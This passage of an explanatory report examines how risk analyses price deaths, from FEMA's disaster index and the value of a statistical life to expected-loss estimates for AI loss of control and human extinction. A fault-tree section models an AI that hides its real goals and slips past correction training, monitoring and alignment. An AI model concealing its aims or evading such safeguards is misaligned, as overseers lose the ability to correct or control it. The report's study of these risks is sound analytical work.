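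The weight for injuries is cruder, because the index counts every injury as a tenth of a death, whether it is a broken wrist or a spinal injury. The county's 0.2 deaths a year could therefore also be 0.1 deaths and one injury. FEMA used a finer scale in its 2009 software for judging grants. Adjusters International lists the values as $5.8 million for a death, $1.088 million for an injury that needs a hospital stay, $90,000 for one that a doctor treats the same day, and $12,000 for one that people treat themselves. On that scale, ten people treated and sent home cost $900,000, compared with $5.8 million if each injury is priced at a tenth of a death.

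Choices like these can change which counties rank highest. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit of the index by the US Congress's audit office, found that FEMA did not consistently test how its results respond to changes in data and method. FEMA's parent department rejected the recommendation to do so, partly because it plans no further updates to the data. Recalculating the ranks at two or three VSLs would be an easy test. FEMA also publishes separate scores for buildings, people and agriculture, so users who disagree with the dollar value placed on a life can use those instead of the total.

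An index of AI threats could use the same formula. For threats without past losses, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, it would have to use expert judgment instead of FEMA's historical records.

### Where the VSL comes from

Economists estimate a VSL from choices in which people trade money for small risks:

VSL = money accepted or paid ÷ change in the risk of death

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one has an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, one additional death is expected each year, and together they earn an extra $14.2 million, which is the VSL.

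Jobs differ in many ways besides their risk of death, so economists use statistical models that compare thousands of workers and adjust for education, experience, industry and the risk of injury. If hourly pay rises by 7.1 cents for each additional annual death per 100,000 workers, a person who works 2,000 hours a year earns an extra $142 for that risk. Across 100,000 workers, the extra pay totals $14.2 million for one additional expected death. Economists can make similar estimates from how much more people pay for safer cars.

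Surveys ask people directly how much they would pay to reduce a risk of death. In an example from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, people would pay an average of $10 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, which implies a VSL of $1 million. Surveys can cover risks that no job involves, but respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Their answers also change little with the size of a small risk. If they would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and only $60 to remove one five times as large, the first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and the second $1.2 million.

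The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. It was $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure each year for inflation and real income growth, since richer people pay more for safety.

These methods estimate how people trade money against small risks of death, not what a person's life is worth. A worker who accepts $1,420 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $14.2 million to be killed. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid near-certain death, and a worse guide to the dollar value of preventing extinction.

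### The combined total and a ranking that reverses

With a VSL, an analyst can put both kinds of loss into one figure:

combined ALE = financial ALE + VSL × expected deaths + priced injuries

The AI-controlled chemical plant described earlier had a financial ALE of $600,000 and 0.08 expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the deaths add $1.136 million. If an accident would also injure 20 people, the plant has 0.4 expected injuries a year. Valuing each injury at a tenth of the VSL adds $568,000. The combined ALE is about $2.3 million, almost three-quarters of which comes from harm to people.

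The choice of VSL can decide which of two threats is worse. Suppose threat A costs $50 million and kills two people in an average year, while threat B costs $10 million and kills six:

| VSL | Threat A | Threat B | Worse threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $50 million | $10 million | A |
| $3 million | $56 million | $28 million | A |
| $10 million | $70 million | $70 million | Equal |
| $11.6 million | $73.2 million | $79.6 million | B |
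| $14.2 million | $78.4 million | $95.2 million | B |

The ranking reverses at the break-even VSL:

break-even VSL = difference in financial ALE ÷ difference in expected deaths = $40 million ÷ 4 = $10 million

The financial losses and the VSL have to be in the same year's dollars. The Department of Transportation's VSL was $9.9 million for 2016 and $10.2 million for 2017, so an analyst who updated the VSL but left the losses in 2016 dollars would have seen the ranking reverse for no good reason.

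An error in the expected deaths can matter as much. If threat B killed four people a year instead of six, the break-even VSL would be $20 million, and A would be worse at every value in the table.

### The case for and against pricing lives

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2004), in *Priceless*, argue that life and health have no meaningful price and that converting them into dollars hides moral choices in a technical calculation. They especially object to treating a death as a collection of small risks. Ten thousand people may each have accepted $1,420, but one of them dies, and no payment would have persuaded that person to agree to die. They also doubt that wages reflect free choices about risk, because many people in dangerous jobs have few alternatives and don't know the risks.

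Sunstein (2014), in *Valuing Life*, argues that regulators can't avoid trading money against risk and should use the trades people make for themselves. Suppose a rule costs each household $500 a year and removes a risk that the household would pay only $100 to avoid. The rule forces the household to buy safety at a price it would refuse, which leaves it $400 a year worse off by its own valuation. It could have spent the $500 on things it values more, including other kinds of safety.

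This is a good defense when the people at risk also pay for the protection, but it is weaker when one party gains and another bears the risk. Suppose a company earns $1 billion by releasing an AI model that increases strangers' risk of death. The amount those strangers would pay to avoid the risk is a measure of part of their loss, but it doesn't give the company permission to impose that risk. The more specific objections below mostly have practical answers, though some leave part of this problem unsolved.

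### Counting one death twice

A VSL already includes most of what people lose by dying, including the income they would have spent on themselves. Adding a victim's lost earnings or compensation to the family therefore counts much of the same loss twice. If the $30 million average cost of an accident at the chemical plant includes $8 million in compensation for four deaths, removing that compensation lowers the financial ALE from $600,000 to $440,000. Medical bills and cleanup costs that other people pay should stay in the financial ALE.

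Which items to count depends on whose loss the analyst is measuring. A company deciding how much cash to set aside should count compensation and leave out the VSL, since it won't have to pay $14.2 million per death. But Viscusi (2018) argues in *Pricing Lives* that companies should use the VSL when making decisions about safety. Courts usually award much less than the VSL for a death, so a company that considers only the compensation it would pay will spend too little on safety.

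### Rich and poor countries

People with less money can pay less to reduce a risk, so estimates of the VSL are lower in poorer countries. The OECD has compared 277 VSL studies from 49 countries, according to Resources for the Future. Analysts who lack a local study often adjust a foreign one by income:

local VSL = US VSL × (local income ÷ US income)^elasticity

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures how strongly the VSL responds to income. If it is 1, a country with a tenth of US income has a VSL of $1.42 million. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people there would then count as a $142 billion loss, while the same number of US deaths would count as $1.42 trillion. A funder that chose defenses by these dollar losses would protect rich countries first.

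Sunstein replies that a low VSL can be right for a poor country's own budget. A government that spent as if its citizens had American incomes would have to take money from schools and clinics. This argument doesn't apply when a company in a rich country creates the risk, because poor people's inability to pay for protection is no reason for the company to give them less. For a threat that crosses borders, one VSL for everyone is easier to defend. But the ranking of threats A and B reverses again at Righetti's lower option of $3 million, so an analyst who uses one VSL for everyone still has to choose its value.

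### Risks people did not choose

Most people think it is worse to impose a deadly risk on someone than to let a person accept it knowingly, but converting deaths into dollars counts both kinds of death the same. Suppose threat A is a self-driving truck that kills two bystanders a year, and threat B is a testing program that kills six well-paid volunteers a year who understood the danger. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, the deaths from B add $56.8 million more to the expected annual loss than the deaths from A.

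An analyst could give more weight to bystanders' deaths. Doubling the VSL for those deaths raises A's total to $106.8 million, above B's $95.2 million, and makes A the worse threat. But market data can't provide that multiplier, and surveys about involuntary risks give only a rough estimate. It is simpler to list expected deaths separately for users, workers and bystanders, so that officials can see who bears the risk before anyone adds up the deaths. Consent then remains a question about what a company may do, separate from how much harm it causes.

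### Age and years of life

A single VSL also assigns the same dollar value to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance to value a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 and returned to one VSL for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

The choice could affect how a regulator ranks AI products. Suppose a companion chatbot is linked to five deaths a year among children who would have lived another 70 years, and a medication-planning system to ten deaths among patients who would have lived another eight:

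| Method | Chatbot | Medication system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One VSL of $14.2 million | $71 million | $142 million |
| Children's VSL doubled | $142 million | $142 million |
| Years of life lost | 350 | 80 |

Counting years of life makes sense if the aim is to give people as much life as possible. The main objection is that older people's deaths then count for very little, even though people with few years left may still pay a great deal to keep them. A single VSL is simpler and treats people equally in one sense, but it isn't neutral about age. Publishing the ages along with the total lets readers use either method.

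### Harms without an accepted price

FEMA's index includes only buildings, crops, deaths and injuries. AI systems can also cause harms such as loss of privacy or wrongful arrest, and the available dollar values for these harms are poor. *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) found that the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give access to it. A year's loss of privacy for 1,000 people could therefore be valued at $60,000 or $960,000. Under federal law, the US government pays up to $50,000 for each year of unjust imprisonment, but few people would agree to spend a year in prison for that amount.

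Better measurement may not close these gaps. Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose an official can't decide whether it is better to prevent 20 wrongful arrests or $3 million of theft. If the two were equally good, preventing another $1,000 of theft would settle the matter. If it doesn't, the options are incommensurable, and there is no exact exchange rate for the analyst to find. Raz adds that part of having some goods, such as friendship, is refusing to exchange them for money.

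An official with one budget must still choose, and give something up, whether or not the values are comparable. This is the best reply to Raz's argument, but it doesn't show that the choice measures a price, because the official may choose for other reasons, such as a duty not to arrest innocent people. An analyst can accept Raz's argument and still use a value of a statistical life (VSL) for small risks of death, which people trade for money every day, while reporting the loss of liberty separately from the dollar total. Omitting that loss from the report would be a mistake. The government's guidelines, as Resources for the Future quotes them, tell analysts not to exclude an important cost or benefit "even if it cannot be placed in dollar terms."

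### False precision

Threat B's combined ALE of $95.2 million is less precise than it looks because its inputs are uncertain. If the expected deaths could be anywhere from one to 30 a year, the total could range from $24 million to $436 million. Converting deaths into dollars makes this uncertainty easier to overlook, because the reader sees a single dollar amount without the guess behind it. The usual remedy is to publish a range and to show the deaths before converting them to dollars. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead stopped assigning a dollar value to the deaths.

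### The EPA leaves out the deaths

Joselow (2026) reports in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that for decades the EPA used the value of avoided asthma attacks and early deaths to justify clean-air rules. In January 2026 the agency published limits on pollution from new gas turbines, such as those in power plants. In the accompanying analysis, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, the two pollutants behind most of the benefits in its earlier analyses. It would keep reporting emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects again.

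The agency mainly argued that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision." It had often multiplied each ton of pollution by a national average benefit, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the local chemistry and how many people live nearby. The health effects are also less certain where the air is already fairly clean.

For the turbine rule, the analysis leaves a reader with these figures, in present values at a 3% discount rate:

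| Effect of the rule, 2025–2032 | EPA's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of stricter limits | $19.4 million |
| Savings from looser limits | $53.2–106.4 million |
| Net saving | $33.8–87.0 million |
| Nitrogen oxide emissions, all years added | From 765 tons less to 220 tons more |
| Deaths caused or prevented | None given |

Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, and the EPA's text links fine particles to premature death. At $14.2 million per death, roughly two to six additional deaths would cancel the savings, but a reader can't tell from the tonnage whether the rule would cause that many, cause none, or prevent some. The estimates also cover different periods, since the savings include 30 years of fuel for each turbine built by 2032, but the emissions are counted only to 2032.

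According to a New York Times headline quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the EPA had valued human life at "Zero Dollars." The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, responded that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). He may be right about how officials will decide, but leaving deaths out of a dollar total has the same effect on that total as a VSL of zero. In the first row of the earlier table, for example, threat A looks five times as bad as threat B, even though B kills three times as many people.

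Resources for the Future, a research group whose economists have long worked on such estimates, accuses the EPA of applying its concern about uncertainty to health benefits but not to costs. The agency still publishes costs in dollars, although those are uncertain too, and discusses that uncertainty in a single paragraph without numbers. Resources for the Future also points out that the EPA had given ranges for its health estimates for decades and had used expert elicitation to assess the uncertainty in the link between fine particles and deaths. The complaint about national averages is reasonable, especially for a small rule that affects a few places, but the EPA could address it with a wider range or better local modeling without leaving the deaths out.

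The turbine rule is small, and the same omission would matter far more in larger rules. When the EPA tightened its fine-particle standard in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates about $780 billion in additional losses from air pollution after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants. Environmental groups have challenged the turbine rule, which is much less strict than the Biden administration's proposal, according to Newsday. The Environmental Defense Fund argues in a filing that failing to quantify and consider the health benefits is unlawful.

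California's law and Srivastava's method also avoid pricing deaths, but they keep a separate measure of harm to people, while the EPA's analysis replaces it with tons of pollution. SaferAI's models of attacks on electricity networks also lack such a measure because they count only money, so a safeguard that prevented deaths but little financial damage would look almost worthless in them.

### Alternatives to a single total

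The simplest alternative is to report expected deaths and dollar losses side by side. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk, says analysts can express average annual loss in money or in other terms, such as fatalities.

Adding the break-even VSL helps officials choose when each threat is worse in one respect. It can also show whether an unpriced harm matters. Suppose threat A exposes the private records of 1,000 people a year as well. If P is the price of exposing one person's records, the two threats are equally bad when:

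VSL = $10 million + 250 × P

At a VSL of $14.2 million, A is worse than B only if P is above $16,800. Officials who think an ordinary leak does less than that much harm to each person can rank B as worse without agreeing on a price for privacy. The method is awkward to use when there are many threats or unpriced harms, because each comparison has its own break-even point.

Multi-criteria analysis handles longer lists by giving each kind of harm an explicit weight. An analyst might score each threat from zero to one on deaths and on damage, giving the worst threat on each measure a one, and weight the two scores equally. If Threat A scores 1 for damage and 0.33 for deaths, its average is 0.67. If Threat B scores 0.2 for damage and 1 for deaths, its average is 0.60, so A ranks as worse.

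These weights imply a price of about $8.3 million per death, because six deaths count the same as $50 million. That price depends on which threats are listed. If the analyst adds a threat C that costs $100 million a year and kills nobody, the damage scores of A and B fall by half. Their averages become 0.42 and 0.55, the implied price doubles to $16.7 million, and B is now worse than A, even though neither threat has changed. Fixing the scales before listing the threats prevents this, and publishing the implied price per death lets readers judge whether the weights are reasonable.

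A combined total suits an agency like FEMA, which can't negotiate weights for thousands of places, as long as the agency states its value of a statistical life (VSL) and also reports deaths separately. For a decision about a few AI threats, the total adds no information beyond separate figures for money and deaths with a break-even VSL, and it depends on a dollar value per life that officials may reject.

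## Loss of control and human extinction

Governments use a value of a statistical life (VSL) to price a small number of expected deaths. Some researchers have gone further and priced the death of everyone. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, study what could happen if people lost control of an AI system. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios with enough detail to put a dollar value on:

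| Scenario | Basis for the value | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of all people | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion |
| Decades of economic dislocation | Fall in output in the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Release of several biological weapons | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Security AI that paralyzes the United States | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
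| Conflict between the US and China | Lost trade | $5.5 trillion |
| Three months of blackouts in the US and EU | Value of the missing electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious | One year's medical costs | $6.3 billion |
| AI that steals from financial systems | Amount stolen | $3 billion |

Stix and colleagues needed these values only to plot the scenarios on a logarithmic severity scale from 0 to 100. A tenfold error moves a scenario about seven points on that scale, but it makes an ALE ten times too high or too low.

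The figure for extinction is the average of $600 trillion, from the judge and law professor Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), and $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world. It is an SLE. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so anyone who wants an ALE has to supply one:

| Yearly probability of extinction | Financial ALE | Human ALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $54 billion | 800,000 deaths |
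| 1 in a million | $540 million | 8,000 deaths |

No evidence rules out either row. Extinction can happen only once, so these figures are the expected loss for the coming year, and records of past years cannot confirm them.

Some specialists would choose a much higher probability than either. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which gives an ALE of $5.7 trillion and 84 million deaths. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people who estimate the chance of "doom" define it differently. Some mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Multiplying the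 second group's estimates by the losses from extinction would overstate the expected loss.

### Calculating the probability with a fault tree

A fault tree splits an accident into the paths that could lead to it. For each path, the analyst multiplies the chance that a threat arises by the chance that each safeguard fails, then adds up the paths. A fault-tree study from June 2026 applied this to loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. For an AI that hides its real goals, the central values are:

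0.20 chance of the threat × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The last three numbers are the chances of failure for training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and aligning it with human aims. Adding five more paths and running a Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That range is far too narrow. The simulation draws each input separately, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The total would be 4.3% if every input were at the low end of its range and 30% if every input were at the high end. The inputs could well be wrong in the same direction, because they come from a small group of books, reports and surveys whose writers share many assumptions.

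For many of the safeguards, those sources contain no failure rate, so the researchers inferred one from general remarks about how hard the problem is. They based some of the threat probabilities partly on experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe. The final result agrees with such estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates helped produce the result.

The study also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers interpret this as the severity if control is lost, and as a sign that safeguards would contain most of the harm. But their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing 1.85 by that chance gives about 14.4, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together. The 1.85 figure is therefore not evidence that the harm would be mild.

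This study can't yield an ALE because it measures harm in ratings and puts extinction in the same category as human marginalization. It does show which assumptions most affect its total. Moving all six threat probabilities from low to high raises the total from 8.2% to 17.9%, a much larger change than any group of safeguards produces. Its ranking of safeguards is less informative, since alignment techniques rank above access controls largely because they appear in three paths instead of one.

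### Posner's expected-cost reasoning

Posner tried to make decisions about catastrophes without knowing their probabilities exactly. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, starts from an ordinary yearly average: a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year, and a government should compare that yearly loss with the yearly cost of protection. For rarer disasters, *Catastrophe* reverses the calculation:

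implied yearly probability = yearly spending on prevention ÷ loss if the disaster happens

If the implied probability is far below the best estimate of the real one, society is spending too little. Parson (2007) reviews the book's examples in *The Big One*. The world was spending about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. Dividing this by $600 trillion, the assumed cost of extinction, gives an implied probability of about 1 in 150 million a year. Scientists expect an asteroid large enough to cause extinction every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looks roughly right.

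A smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people might strike once in 250,000 years. Posner values that loss at $3 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year, and by that estimate the $4 million is far too little.

Posner's smaller asteroid strike costs five times as much as extinction because he used a different value for a life in each case. The $600 trillion cost of extinction is 6 billion deaths, doubled to include future people, at $50,000 each. Posner used this value only for risks below one in a million, and used about $2 million per life for the smaller asteroid. Parson finds none of the reasons for the lower value persuasive. Multiplying by the probability already gives a rare disaster less weight, so lowering the value of each life as well counts its rarity twice.

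The Playbook's figure has the same problem. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, Posner's rule would require the higher value per life. Extinction would then cost $24 quadrillion, and the ALE would be $2.4 trillion instead of the $60 billion it is at $50,000 per life. Stix and colleagues also use $50,000 per life for the pandemic that kills about a third of humanity, without saying that its probability is below one in a million.

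In Posner's analysis of a particle collider, whether the machine is worth running depends on the probability assigned to a catastrophe. Some physicists had considered a remote chance that the collider would create matter able to destroy the Earth. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss over ten years was about $500 million, enough to turn a $400 million net benefit into a $100 million loss. With the upper limits on the probability that two scientific teams had calculated, the expected loss could be as low as $10 million or $10,000, and the collider would be worth running. Parson concludes that numbers this easy to change are of little help in such a decision.

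Posner's rule also ignores the effect of additional spending. As Parson points out, the right amount to spend on a risk that nobody can reduce is zero, however large the expected loss.

### Jones's model of what to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes the effect of spending in its calculation. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

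In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*)

The model weighs this reduction against the consumption people give up. Each further sacrifice hurts more because they have less left to spend. The best share is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

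| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the danger instead of ten | 10.2% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a statistical life because the model multiplies the two. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

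With the other baseline values unchanged, optimal spending in the model is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. A yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is below that threshold, at about 0.1% over a decade. The expected loss would still be large, but the first dollars spent would reduce it too little to be worth their cost. That conclusion depends on how effective spending is, which nobody has measured either. If some safety measures are cheap and work well, spending on those would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

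Jones assumes that companies will develop the AI and asks only how much to spend on safety, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, asks whether to develop it at all. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, the planner in their baseline model would accept an immediate extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. If nearly all the risk came 50 years later, the limit would rise to 1.2%, mainly because the model discounts the future by 3% a year.

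### Prices that nobody could pay

At the US government's VSL of $14.2 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $114 quadrillion, more than 200 times the world's wealth. But a VSL applies to small risks, and Parson notes that standard models treat it as constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000. Above that level, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk depends increasingly on their wealth.

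A defender of the calculation can reasonably reply that a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction is a small risk for each person. This suggests a better calculation, which adds up what each person would pay to avoid that risk. At $14.2 million per life, each person would pay $1,420 a year, or $11.4 trillion in total. An average American could afford $1,420, but someone who earns $1,000 a year could not. If everyone instead paid the same share of income as the average American, about 1.7%, the total would be about $1.9 trillion a year.

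That is about 35 times the $54 billion that the Playbook's figure gives for the same probability and number of deaths. It is also incomplete, since it covers only what people would pay to avoid their own deaths. Many would presumably also pay to save their children, their culture or humanity as a whole.

World wealth, $487 trillion, is a worse measure of the loss. Houses and shares are valuable because people can use or sell them, and after extinction nobody would be left to suffer their loss. The method also counts the death of a person who owns nothing as no loss. Nor does it measure physical damage, since a virus could kill everyone without destroying any property.

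Averaging this figure with Posner's doesn't make either more reliable, because this one is the value of property, while his is the value of lives lost. The two are close only because Posner valued each life at $50,000. At $2 million per life, his figure would be about 50 times the world's wealth.

### Adding up several catastrophes

Expected deaths from different threats still add up, apart from a small correction because nobody can die twice. What people would pay to prevent those threats does not. Martin and Pindyck (2015) demonstrate this in *Averting Catastrophes*. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up permanently to prevent a catastrophe. With the degree of risk aversion that Jones uses, the share for preventing several together satisfies:

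1 ÷ (1 − *w* for all) − 1 = sum of [1 ÷ (1 − *w* for each) − 1]

Suppose people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent an AI catastrophe, 40% to prevent an engineered pandemic and 40% to prevent a nuclear war. They could not give up the sum, 120%, to prevent all three. The formula gives 67% instead, because paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so each further cut in consumption hurts them more.

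If a government evaluated these threats separately, three programs that each cost 35% of consumption could therefore all pass their own tests, but nobody could pay for all three. Martin and Pindyck conclude that governments have to consider major catastrophes jointly when choosing which to avert. For small programs, the error from evaluating them separately is negligible, because three shares of 0.1% add up to almost exactly 0.3%.

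Preventing one cause of extinction is worth less if another is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Jones's model can include the other causes by giving less weight to the future.

### When the average has no limit

Some heavy-tailed losses have no finite average at all. Suppose every AI accident costs at least $1 million, and losses above any given amount become ten times rarer when that amount is 100 times larger. The average loss per accident depends on where the analyst stops counting:

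| Largest loss allowed | Average loss per accident |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $62 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion |
| $543.5 trillion | $47 billion |
| $114 quadrillion | $674 billion |
| No limit | Infinite |

With no limit on the size of a loss, an ALE has no finite value. More simulations would not help, because the average would jump whenever a larger loss appeared.

Weitzman (2009) found a related problem in the economics of climate change, known as the dismal theorem. When people have little evidence about how bad a catastrophe could be, they are also unsure how widely outcomes vary, so extreme outcomes remain fairly likely. Common economic models also assume that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions can make the expected benefit of protecting the future infinite, which implies that society should give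 up almost everything it has today. Weitzman did not recommend that, but he showed that the answer could depend on the limit an analyst sets on the worst possible loss, roughly the value of civilization.

Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events* that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including very heavy tails and strong risk aversion. People may also learn about a danger in time to respond. Pindyck (2011) argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that the value of an extra dollar should have an upper limit even in a disaster. With such a limit, a distribution without heavy tails can justify as much spending as one with them.

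These replies remove the infinity, since the human ALE for a finite present population is finite, but the estimate still depends on the worst case. In the table, raising the largest loss from the Playbook's value of extinction to the one based on the US government's VSL multiplies the average by 14. A heavy-tailed estimate that includes extinction therefore mostly reflects the value the analyst chose for extinction. Jones avoids the theorem by assuming a single catastrophe with a finite cost, so the case for large spending doesn't need infinite losses.

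### Whether future generations count

All of these figures change if the loss from extinction includes the lives of people who would have been born later. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, sets out both views and favors giving future lives some weight, because much of what people value, including human progress, depends on humanity continuing.

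How much weight to give future generations depends partly on discounting. Economists often discount future money by 3% to 5% a year, but Leigh objects to applying such rates to lives. At 5%, the life of Christopher Columbus would be worth more than those of all 8 billion people alive today. A better reason to count distant generations for less is that something other than AI might end humanity before they are born.

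Suppose there would otherwise be 130 million births a year, and the yearly probability of extinction from AI is one in a million:

| Who counts | Lives lost in extinction | Expected loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 lives |
| Also future births, discounted at 5% a year | 10.6 billion | 10,600 lives |
| Also future births, discounted at 1% a year | 21 billion | 21,000 lives |
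| Also births over the next 550 years | 80 billion | 80,000 lives |
| Also a trillion future people, counted equally | About 1 trillion | 1 million lives |

If existential risk from all causes stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, humanity would last about 550 years on average. At about 130 million births a year, it would have to survive for about 7,700 years to reach a trillion future people. Very large estimates of the number of future people therefore usually assume that the risk will fall.

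One difficulty with the total view is that it can favor an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller, much happier one. Another is that it makes extinction a loss only if future lives would be good on balance, which nobody can know. Unborn people would not die in an extinction, so an analyst should list them separately from expected deaths. Readers who hold a person-affecting view can then leave them out.

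In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present population raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should not rely on future generations to justify such spending, because counting potential future people fully would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government could not impose. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

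The lower the annual probability of human extinction from AI, the more the case for preventing it depends on the value given to future people. At 1% a year, the expected deaths among people now alive would be 80 million a year, more than currently die from all causes, and the case for action would hardly need to count future generations. At one in a million, the expected deaths would be 8,000 a year, and the weight given to future people could decide whether an expensive safeguard was worthwhile.
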